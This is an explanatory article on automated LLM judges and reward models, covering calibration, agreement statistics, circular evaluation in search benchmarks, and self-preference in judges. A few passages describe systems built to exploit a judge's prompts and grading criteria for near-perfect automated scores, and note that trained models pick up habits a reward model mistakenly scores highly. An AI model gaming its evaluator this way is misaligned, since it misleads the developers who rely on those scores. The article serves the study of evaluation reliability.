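# Automated judges calibrated on the outputs of the AI models they grade

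## How automated judges are built and calibrated

An automated judge is an AI model that grades the output of other AI models. It may score each answer, rank several answers, or mark each one as a pass or fail. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), developers use the verdicts to compare models, to reward a model during training, and to decide which machine-written text is good enough to train on. Older methods relied on human graders, who are slow and expensive, or on programs that count how many words an answer shares with a reference text, which suit translation better than open-ended writing. A large language model can follow written grading instructions and apply them to as many answers as its operator will pay for.

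An automated judge's standard very often comes from earlier models. Their answers serve as graded examples, their text goes into the training data, and sometimes they write the grading criteria. If the evaluated model descends from those same models, a high score could mean that its answers are good, or only that they resemble the answers developers used to tune the judge. Telling these apart requires knowing how the judge was built.

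### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest setting, the judge bases its verdict only on a single block of text. The formula in the survey by You and colleagues is ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the answer being evaluated, C is everything else the developer supplies, and ŷ is the verdict. C normally contains the task given to the evaluated model, and often a rubric, which is a written list of criteria such as whether the answer is correct and whether it addresses the question. C may also include few-shot examples, which are sample answers with grades that show the judge what standard to apply. Some judges also get a reference answer for comparison.

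*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise judging (one answer at a time), pairwise judging (which of two is better) and listwise judging (rank the whole set). Results from one method can't be reliably converted into results from another, because a judge can give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 and then pick B in a direct comparison. Besides the verdict, a judge may return an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

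By 2023, some of the supporting material for automated judges already came from AI models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge of chatbots. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 passed wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved the problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference answer to grade against, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

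Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three few-shot examples to the prompt, with answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an open model, and verdicts from GPT-4. With the examples, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped in 77.5% of cases, up from 65.0%. They left the examples out of their main experiments because the longer prompts cost four times as much and it was unclear whether the examples introduced new biases.

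*Who judges the judges?* (2026) later gave that worry some support. It describes an experiment that put five annotated examples per criterion in the prompts of four small judges. Agreement with the labels rose by 5 to 12 percentage points for three of them. For the fourth, overall agreement hardly changed, but it rose by 44 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. The experiment had only 44 usable cases, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

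### Reward models

A reward model usually gets a prompt and an answer, with no rubric or examples, and returns a single number. Its grading standard is contained in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts.

To build one, developers typically take a finished language model and add a small layer that outputs a number where the model would otherwise produce the next word. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, started life as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an existing chat model. The developers then train it on preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores r into a probability that answer A beats answer B:

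P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability the reward model assigns to the answer that won. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the winner's score and lowering the loser's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score on its own therefore does not mean "correct" or "good enough", which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and not "an absolute measurement device". Developers still train a second model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and the second model can pick up habits that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

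Models can supply every part of a preference pair, though a person sometimes chooses between the two answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the rejected answer may come from an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved earlier in its training. The label may come from human annotators, a prompted language model or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). In one of the datasets behind *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), models wrote the conversations and both candidate answers, and another model, Qwen-3-32B, chose the better answer by voting 32 times on each pair. Human annotators and model judges together curated 26 million of the 40 million pairs behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

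### Calibration, step by step

Calibration means adjusting a judge's prompt, rubric, examples, weights or cut-off score until its verdicts match a chosen set of labels. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "fitting the prompt to labels". Teams differ in the details but work in much the same order.

Developers begin by collecting outputs from existing models, because the model they eventually want to grade often does not exist yet. This is the most obvious point at which text from earlier models enters the process. Shahidi and colleagues at Meta had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempt 579 programming tasks and kept 417 attempts, so everything their judge learned about good and bad code came from one model's successes and failures.

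The outputs then need labels. In the Meta experiment, hidden software tests supplied them, passing 353 attempts and failing 64. In other cases, people label the outputs. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts about specific model outputs, turned the interviews into written standards, and asked a largely separate pool of experts to apply those standards to a varied set of model responses. Labels like these contain no model's opinion, but the outputs the experts discuss still come from existing models, so those models' mistakes partly shape even a rubric that humans wrote. If a model does the labelling, its preferences also affect the labels.

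Developers increasingly use another model to adjust the judge. In the Meta experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. After each round, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the disagreements between verdicts and labels and proposed changes to the judge's prompt. Every new reason to fail an answer had to come with a new reason to pass one, so that the judge would not drift toward rejecting everything. The models that wrote the answers, edited the prompt and judged the answers all belonged to one model family (models from one developer that share ancestry, training data or both). The labels came from tests, outside that family, which makes this a relatively well-protected case.

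*TAG* (2026) describes a similar loop as an algorithm. Each round takes a small random batch of examples with expert labels, and the judge grades each example three times, with the majority vote deciding the result. A stronger model then revises the criteria, under instructions to reduce false acceptances first. Developers who adjust the judge's weights instead of its prompt do the equivalent by training it on the labels, so the outputs of earlier models directly shape its parameters.

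Careful teams then test the judge on examples they didn't use to adjust it. On 85 such tasks, the Meta team's rubric-based judge accepted 89% of the good patches before adjustment and 95% after. The share of bad patches it accepted fell from half to 36%, though the 36% is rough because there were only 13 bad patches. Goldfarb and colleagues stop refining the judge when agreement no longer improves, or when the judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. They change only the judge and keep the written standards fixed throughout.

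Finally, the developers freeze the judge and apply it to the next model. A small set of reviews can then influence a large amount of output, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). Six co-authors wrote 120 reviews of 83 short model-written texts. The team used these reviews to tune a judge through about 50 prompt revisions, with Claude Opus 4.6 proposing and testing changes. They then used the frozen judge to guide the prompts of several candidate text generators and to help pick the one that annotated 51.4 million documents.

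The procedure does not guarantee that a judge will do as well on the new model's answers as on the old ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats sharing one calibration across several models as a choice that needs justification. The reward models in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) picked the preferred answer in roughly 55–60% of ordinary chat pairs from batches later than their training data, compared with 50% for random guessing. One of them reached 74% on a batch it had trained on.

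### Error rates and agreement

Suppose that a new model's answers are truly good 70% of the time, and that the judge accepts 95% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. For 1,000 answers this gives:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Bad answers | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

The judge's true-positive rate is 95% and its false-positive rate is 40%. Its pass rate of 78.5% is 8.5 points above the true pass rate, and this difference is the judge–truth gap. The numbers are invented, but the first two are close to the calibrated Meta judge's 95% and 36%.

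Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the general formula:

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on two models, it therefore multiplies the real difference between their scores by TPR − FPR, where TPR and FPR are the two rates just defined. That factor is 0.55 in the example, so a real ten-point improvement shows up as 5.5 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge of this kind overrates weak models and underrates very strong ones. The judge in the example switches from overrating to underrating at a true rate of about 89%. Human labels can correct the reported score, provided that the error rates in the labelled sample also hold for the new model.

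Most reports give neither error rate. They give raw agreement, the share of answers on which judge and label coincide, which here is (665 + 180) / 1,000, or 84.5%. That sounds reassuring until one notices that a judge which accepted every answer without looking would agree with the labels 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

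Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. In the example that is 0.70 × 0.785 + 0.30 × 0.215 = 0.614, so κ = (0.845 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 0.60. The judge that accepts everything gets a κ of 0, and a perfect judge gets 1. After 50 revisions, the judge in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* had about 80% agreement and a κ of 0.55, up from 0.37, though κ could vary by 0.13 between runs of the same prompt.

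Kappa has the weakness that it depends on the share of good answers as well as on the judge's error rates. If 95% of the new model's answers were good and the error rates stayed the same, raw agreement would rise to 93% but κ would fall to 0.44. Collot and colleagues therefore prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good answers accepted and the share of bad answers rejected, which is 77.5% in both cases. They describe a test set in which 8.3% of the answers broke a rule. A judge that caught 57% of the violations had higher raw accuracy than one that caught 76%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the far more numerous harmless answers.

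### From "over 80%" to the 2026 audit

Much of the early confidence in automated judges rests on their raw agreement with human graders. Zheng and colleagues had six models of the time answer the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human graders, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of comparisons, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for pairs in which one model was much stronger. A developer comparing a new version with the last one is usually comparing closely matched models, where agreement is near 70%.

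*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) is a much larger audit, with about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, every judge reached between 79% and 85% raw agreement, but κ was only between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman et al. attribute the gap to chance agreement, which is probably only part of the explanation. Their raw figure excludes ties, while their κ apparently includes them. With three equally likely outcomes, 85% agreement would correspond to a κ of about 0.78, so some of the gap must come from how the judges handled ties.

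The results on JudgeBench are easier to interpret because its labels mark objective correctness instead of taste. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 67% of the labels (κ = 0.31), and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 96% (κ = 0.88). The same two judges had been close on MT-Bench, at 83% and 85%. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The best judges of early 2026 were therefore very good at this task, even with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or cut short where the provider allowed it. Raw agreement in the eighties on MT-Bench was almost no help in identifying them.

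A judge can also give stable verdicts and still be biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts, yet its choices between the first and second positions were 19 points away from an even split. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting κ, swapping the order of answers, and using at least two different kinds of benchmark. But these checks all pool the answers of many models. A judge with self-preference, an extra lean toward its own answers, can reach the same κ as a judge whose mistakes are spread evenly across models. Telling them apart requires breaking down the results by the model that wrote each answer.

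## What makes an evaluation circular

An evaluation is circular when the judge's standard and the answers it grades come partly from the same source, so they would match to some extent even if the answers were bad. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, describe this as a feedback loop in which the evaluator's assumptions and the developers' design decisions reinforce each other. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a developer can pick up a judge's preferences through training data or through widely used methods.

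### The argument and its weak step

The case against circular grading runs as follows:

1. The judge's standard comes from the outputs of earlier models.
2. The evaluated model's answers resemble those outputs for reasons other than quality, such as shared training data.
3. The judge therefore accepts some of these answers because of the resemblance, and would accept them even if they were bad.
4. So a high score is weak evidence that the answers are good.

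Developers' own accounts of calibration support premise 1, and premise 2 is very likely for successive models from one developer, but premise 3 can fail. In the Meta experiment, the labels came from software tests, so the judge could learn both what makes code work and what Claude's code looks like. Resemblance also doesn't always raise a judge's score. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) had one of Google's Gemini models rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs from search, and another Gemini model grade each passage's relevance. The rewritten passages scored no higher than the human originals.

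Whether premise 4 follows depends on how often the judge passes something bad. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a new model is as likely to be good as bad, and the judge passes good models with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.3. The ratio is 3, so a pass raises the probability that the model is good from 50% to 75%. If resemblance leads the judge to pass bad models with probability 0.8, the ratio drops to 1.125, and a pass raises the probability only to 53%. The judge still passes nine good models in ten, so a developer who tests it only on good models won't detect the change. A fail from the same judge is more informative than a pass, since it lowers the probability from 50% to 33%.

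### Degrees of dependence

Dependence is closest when the same model with the same prompt both selects the output and grades it. It is somewhat looser when the model is the same but the prompts differ. It is looser still when the judge and the evaluated model belong to one family, or when the evaluated model was trained on text from the judge or a related model, which can inflate the evaluated model's scores (preference leakage). It is loosest when the two models only have overlapping training text. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for evaluation, but warn that bias may persist even then, because the training corpora of different models overlap.

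Circularity is a fault in the grading, whereas test-set contamination occurs when the evaluated model saw the test questions or answers during training. Contamination inflates scores even when the graders are human. New questions fix contamination but not circularity. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the difference in *Insider Knowledge* with a report-writing system that exploited the judge's prompts and grading criteria to achieve near-perfect automated scores without a direct leak of the test set. They note that developers could end up in the same position unintentionally by using a model that predicts the criteria well.

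Random judge error is different from circularity. A judge that misgrades answers at random blurs the differences between models but favours none of them, and a larger sample or repeated votes will average the errors out. A circular judge's errors are biased in one direction, so a larger sample makes the result more precise without removing the bias.

Judges can agree closely because they share a bias. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, used four judges from three companies. Their rankings of the models agreed at 0.984 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper presents this as a sign of real differences in quality. Agreement that close rules out random error as the main influence on the rankings, but it doesn't rule out a bias common to all four judges. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which three model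 judges and three human annotators graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with each other far more than the humans did, but their shared pattern of grading differed from human judgment.

If ten judges each pass an output, and each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, the passes together multiply the odds by about 3.2 when the judges' errors are independent. When all ten judges make the same errors, the passes multiply the odds by only 1.125, the same as a single pass.

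### UMBRELA as ranker and judge

The clearest example comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. In 2024 the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which organises shared tests of these systems, ran a test in which each system returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each of 301 queries. Human assessors graded passages for 27 of the queries. UMBRELA, an open-source judge that prompts GPT-4o to grade a passage's relevance to a query, provided automated grades.

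The score was normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is higher when a system puts the most relevant passages first. In its simplest version, it divides the grade of the passage at position i by log₂(i + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order. Take three passages with grades 3, 2 and 0. The best order gives 3 + 2/1.58 + 0 = 4.26. If the irrelevant passage comes first, followed by the 3 and the 2, the total is 0 + 3/1.58 + 2/2 = 2.89, and NDCG is 2.89/4.26, or 0.68.

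UMBRELA and the human assessors ranked the 75 systems in much the same order, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Upadhyay and colleagues, who analysed the results, concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgments. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA as its last step by re-sorting each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, then scoring the new lists once with those same grades and once with the human ones.

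Re-sorting consistently improved the systems' scores under human grading. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grading after re-sorting, which would mean that search was nearly a solved problem. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human grading.

Filtering answers with a judge can both improve them and inflate the score that the same judge later gives them. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. A developer who discards everything the judge rejects keeps 45 good answers and 15 bad ones, so the share of good answers rises from 50% to 75%. If the same judge then grades the remaining answers and repeats its earlier verdicts, it passes all 60, for a score of 100%. The likelihood ratio on this second pass is 1, because the judge passes every remaining answer, good or bad.

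Agreement about the order of the systems also fell:

| Systems compared | τ before re-ranking | τ after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

UMBRELA's ranking of the best systems already differed a good deal from the human ranking before the simulation introduced circularity, and the simulation widened the gap only slightly. Clarke and Dietz also report a τ of −0.40 for the top five after re-ranking. Five systems make only ten pairs, so the two rankings ordered seven of them differently, and with 27 human-graded queries this could easily be noise. The inflated scores are a more reliable result, though some of the inflation may be ordinary leniency that would have been there without the re-ranking.

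The simulation is also an extreme case, because it used the same grades twice. Two real entries by the WaterlooClarke team show looser dependence. One used GPT-4o, the model behind UMBRELA, with a different published prompt and a round of pairwise comparisons. The team designed it to exploit the automated grading, and it came 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human ones. The other used a language model to re-rank the results of the organisers' baseline system. It came 3rd by UMBRELA's grades and 4th by the human ones, so an entry that grades its own passages isn't always badly overrated.

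### BM25 and other rankers as judges

Dietz and colleagues offer a thought experiment about BM25, a classic formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain. If an evaluator declared BM25's top ten documents for each query to be the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score on every query, whatever it returned. Nobody would accept such a test, but using UMBRELA to grade a system that ranks documents by UMBRELA's grades is circular in the same way. The flaw is harder to notice with UMBRELA because its grades agree fairly well with human ones.

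In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this experiment using re-rankers, which are models that re-order the results of a faster search method. They turned eight re-rankers from three families into judges, either by using the model's own "true" or "false" output or by counting every document above a cut-off score as relevant. These judges matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40–50% of comparisons with human assessors. The best family, Rank1, reached a κ of 0.38 to 0.48, depending on the year of the data and the size of the model, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for UMBRELA.

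Each judge then graded nine systems: BM25 alone, and BM25 followed by each of the eight re-rankers. The judges tended to give their own re-ranker the highest score and related re-rankers the next highest. For example, the smaller and larger RankLLaMA models each ranked itself first and the other second. Under human labels, the two scored within 0.01 of each other in each of the three years shown.

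Each judge almost inevitably ranked itself first, since the documents it labels relevant are the ones it has already moved to the top. The preference for related models is more informative, because the set-up didn't guarantee it. Two of the families, RankLLaMA and monoT5, also rated each other well above Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before deciding. In some cases they rated Rank1 close to BM25 alone, although with human labels on the 2019 data, the Rank1 systems had a mean average precision of about 0.40 to 0.42 and BM25 had 0.25. All three families had trained on the same collection of search data, so shared training text on its own doesn't explain which families favoured which.

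Balog and colleagues found an even larger reversal. They compared rankers built on language models with an "oracle" that sorted passages by their human grades. On the 2019 data, the oracle scored an NDCG of 0.892 under human grades, and a Gemini-based ranker scored 0.747. Under grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the oracle scored 0.864 and the ranker 0.947. Balog and colleagues conclude that the judge is biased towards rankers that are also built on language models. But the oracle has a circular advantage too, because it sorts passages by the same human grades used to score it. The reversal shows that human and machine grades differ, and that each set of grades gives higher scores to a ranking built on similar grades. Calling the machine's ranking mistaken assumes that the human grades are correct, which is a reasonable choice for a tool that serves people.

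Circularity can also arise by accident. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write questions that a good report should answer, then scored 59 systems from a 2025 TREC task by how many of the questions their reports covered. Ten of the systems had already used Llama to write similar questions while drafting their reports. When Claude wrote the test questions, the system ranking had a τ of 0.734 with the ranking from human-written questions. When Llama wrote them, τ was 0.319, and the ten systems stood out with inflated scores. Circularity probably explains only part of the gap. Both sets of questions had a τ of 0.505 with a ranking in which humans wrote the questions and also checked the reports, although Claude's questions ordered the top systems better.

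### The claim that a better model cannot help

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that when one language model grades another, the justification is "circular by construction", and that improving or recalibrating the judge cannot fix the circularity.

Romanchuk and Bondar write about AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results. Some tools, such as database queries, return observations of the world, while others only pass the question to a second language model. Romanchuk and Bondar define the warrant for a claim as the observations behind it and the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new, independently validated rule. "Semantic laundering" occurs when a weakly supported claim passes through a tool and is then treated as an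 observation, although the tool added no new observation or validated rule.

They then prove a theorem from three assumptions about the system:

- It treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as interchangeable.
- It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation.
- It lets statements by language models influence how far it trusts a claim.

Suppose an agent claims that a task is low-risk and consults a second model, which agrees. The system records the agreement as an observation and upgrades the claim, though neither model has looked at anything new. Using a stronger second model would not change any of these steps. Romanchuk and Bondar state that the theorem covers only systems that meet all three assumptions. It does not apply to a system that labels model outputs as generated statements and does not count them as observations. Their argument concerns only system design,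 and they report no measurements.

This seems right as an account of what a system may record as observed, but a judge's verdict can still carry information. If a judge passes good answers three times as often as bad ones, a pass is evidence that an answer is good, regardless of how the judge is built. A better model can raise that ratio, as Claude Opus 4.6's large lead over GPT-4o on JudgeBench suggests. The argument still holds that measuring such a lead requires labels from outside the judge. Without them, nobody would know whether the ratio was 3 or 1.125. The theorem also applies equally to a judge from the evaluated model's own family and one from an unrelated developer, so it can't explain why the two RankLLaMA judges disagreed about which of them was better.

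### When checking is easier than producing

A common reply to the charge of circularity is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that two numbers are factors of a third, even if finding them was very hard. A judge might therefore catch errors in the answers of an equally able model, or even in its own.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) builds on this idea for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The experimenters create a contradiction between an answer and its source without telling the judge, which then has to check the answer against the original evidence. This gives the judge a question with a right answer instead of asking which answer it prefers. The source text also counts as an observation in Romanchuk and Bondar's sense, so their objection would not apply to such a judge.

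The reply is weaker where producing and checking are the same task. Ranking passages and grading their relevance both mean predicting relevance, as Clarke and Dietz stress, so UMBRELA had no advantage as a checker over a system that already used it. Even when checking is easier than producing, a check loses much of its value as a measurement once developers use it to select outputs or train systems, because the remaining errors are mostly ones it misses.

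### Measuring dependence

If dependence comes in degrees, the useful question is how much of it a given judge and model have. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, estimated this for 18 models from six families. They looked at wrong answers, because two good models will agree on right answers however independent they are. Their main index averages the following quantity over all questions:

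ease × (1 if both models are wrong, otherwise 0, minus the expected rate of joint failure)

Ease is the share of the other models that answered correctly, and the expected rate is the product of the two models' error probabilities on questions of that difficulty. Suppose 90% of the other models get a question right, and each of the two models being compared has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. When both do fail, the question contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.89, to the average. A second index measures whether the two models choose the same wrong option more often than that option's general appeal would explain.

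Kuai and colleagues found strong dependence within the Llama family. They also found significant links between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three different companies, so a judge from a different company than the model it grades is not necessarily independent of it. They could not tell whether shared training data, similar training methods or something else was responsible.

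The two indices also helped predict where judges would be too generous. Kuai and colleagues estimated them on biology and psychology questions, then had three models judge answers to law and business questions. They measured each judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and calculated how far its precision on each evaluated model's answers fell below its precision over all models. This shortfall had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the first index and 0.52 with the second. On a separate set of mathematics problems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46. A plain correlation between two models' errors was almost no help in predicting the shortfall.

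These relationships are moderate, and precision is an awkward measure of a judge's generosity because it also falls when the graded model gets fewer answers right. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a precision of 92% on a model that is right 80% of the time, and 75% on one that is right half the time. Some of the apparent generosity towards related models could therefore be due to those models being weak.

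## Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is how much more a judge favours its own answer than an equally good answer by another model. It is hard to measure because researchers rarely know which answers are equally good. A judge that picks its own answer 73% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better than the other models'.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out the problem with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

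P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is the true difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts their sum into a probability. P is 0.73 both when the judge's answer is better by 1 and b is 0, and when the answers are equally good and b is 1. These cases can't be distinguished by win rate alone, however many comparisons are made.

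### The self-recognition experiments of 2024

Much of the interest in self-preference goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, in which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on summaries of 2,000 news articles. They showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked it to choose the better summary and to identify its own. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy.

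Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, which raised their accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in line with accuracy. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. In another experiment, they swapped the names when telling the judges who had written each summary. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled with their own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other set, or on Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues describe these results as initial evidence, not proof, that recognition causes the preference.

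They also acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of the summaries. They argue indirectly that when two models judged the same pairs, the rates at which they picked their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so both must have preferred their own at least some of the time. But this can happen without any self-preference. Suppose one model writes the better summary 80% of the time and judges well, so it picks its own at that rate. If the other model guesses, it picks its own 50% of the time, and the rates add up to 130%. Llama 2 came close to guessing, since it reversed its choice in 89% of pairs when the summaries swapped places.

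### Tasks with known answers

One way to control for quality is to use questions that have right answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents on mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. They focused on comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two rates:

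- **Legitimate self-preference:** of the times the judge picked its own answer, how often that answer was the correct one.
- **Harmful self-preference:** of the times the judge's own answer was the wrong one, how often it picked that answer anyway.

On the mathematics problems, the largest Qwen2.5 model had a legitimate rate of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. For example, if a model's answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 comparisons, it might choose its own answer in 90 of those and in 4 of the other 5. Its legitimate rate would then be 96%, because 90 of its 94 votes for itself are right, and its harmful rate would be 80%, because it chose its own answer in 4 of the 5 comparisons where that answer was wrong. Across the 11 models, the harmful rate tended to rise with ability, most clearly on the mathematics and knowledge questions.

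The harmful rate is a better measure than the win rate because the judge's own answer is known to be worse. It still doesn't show why the judge picked that answer. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise a correct solution, and might have accepted the same mistake from anyone.

### Gold judgements

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues instead used a majority vote of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), which they call the gold judgement. Their DBG score is the rate at which a judge picks its own answers minus the rate at which the gold judgement picks them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons. The gold judgement preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen picked itself a little less often than it should have. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which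 preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same comparisons, would have made Qwen look slightly biased towards itself.

The gold judgements also come from models, so Chen, Wang and colleagues compared them with human choices on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The larger model won 66% of the pairs according to the gold judgements and 63% according to the humans. The gold judgements matched the human choices on 74% of the pairs, which gives a κ of about 0.43. They are therefore more trustworthy for averages than for individual pairs.

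Another weakness of the DBG score is that the same bias produces a smaller score when one answer is much better than the other. By the formula above, a bias of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points to the judge's win rate when the answers are equally good, but less than 2 points when its own answer is better by 3.

An incompetent judge can also get a high DBG score without being biased. A judge that guesses will pick its own answer half the time, however bad its answers are, so if those answers deserve to win 8% of the time, it will score 42 points. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but guessing could explain the small model's score.

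### The evaluator-quality baseline

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate self-preference from this kind of incompetence. They begin by defining bias as the average probability with which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share of comparisons in which its answer really is better. They then split the bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

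Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer is better. LSP is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better, and ILSP is the same probability when it is worse. The first product is unearned credit, the judge's support for its own worse answers. The second is unrecognised merit, the support it withholds from its own better answers.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge picks it with probability 0.80 when it is better (LSP) and 0.45 when it is worse (ILSP). Unearned credit is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, unrecognised merit is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, and the bias is the difference, 0.06. If the LSP fell to 0.70, unrecognised merit would rise to 0.18 and the bias would fall to zero, but the judge would still pick its own answer in 45% of the comparisons where that answer is worse. Roytburg and colleagues concentrate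 on ILSP for this reason.

Their baseline measures how much of that 45% depends on whose answer it is. They take the questions on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, and look for another model whose answer also lost to the same reference. The judge then compares this substitute with the reference. If the substitute gets 40% of the vote, only 5 of the original 45 points are self-preference, and the other 40 reflect the judge's difficulty with those questions. They then test statistically whether the average difference is greater than zero.

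Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in total:

- the mathematics, knowledge and programming tasks of Chen, Wei and colleagues;
- the general instructions, translations and truthfulness questions of Chen, Wang and colleagues;
- the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues, with GPT-5 now deciding which summary was better;
- a reading-comprehension experiment by Mahbub and Feng, which had tested whether paraphrasing an answer reduces self-preference.

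### What the 89.6% figure measures

The paper describes its best-known number, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, about half of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, and these cover 89.6% of all self-preference. According to the introduction, the judges' uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, which would leave only about a tenth unexplained.

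The results table supports the introduction. Each of its 54 rows covers one combination of judge and task, and gives the percentage by which ILSP falls once the baseline is subtracted. The average fall is 93.5% over all 54 rows, and 89.6% over the 50 that don't involve news summaries. The abstract's "51%" is close to a different figure, the share of rows that remain significant (28 of 54, or about 52%).

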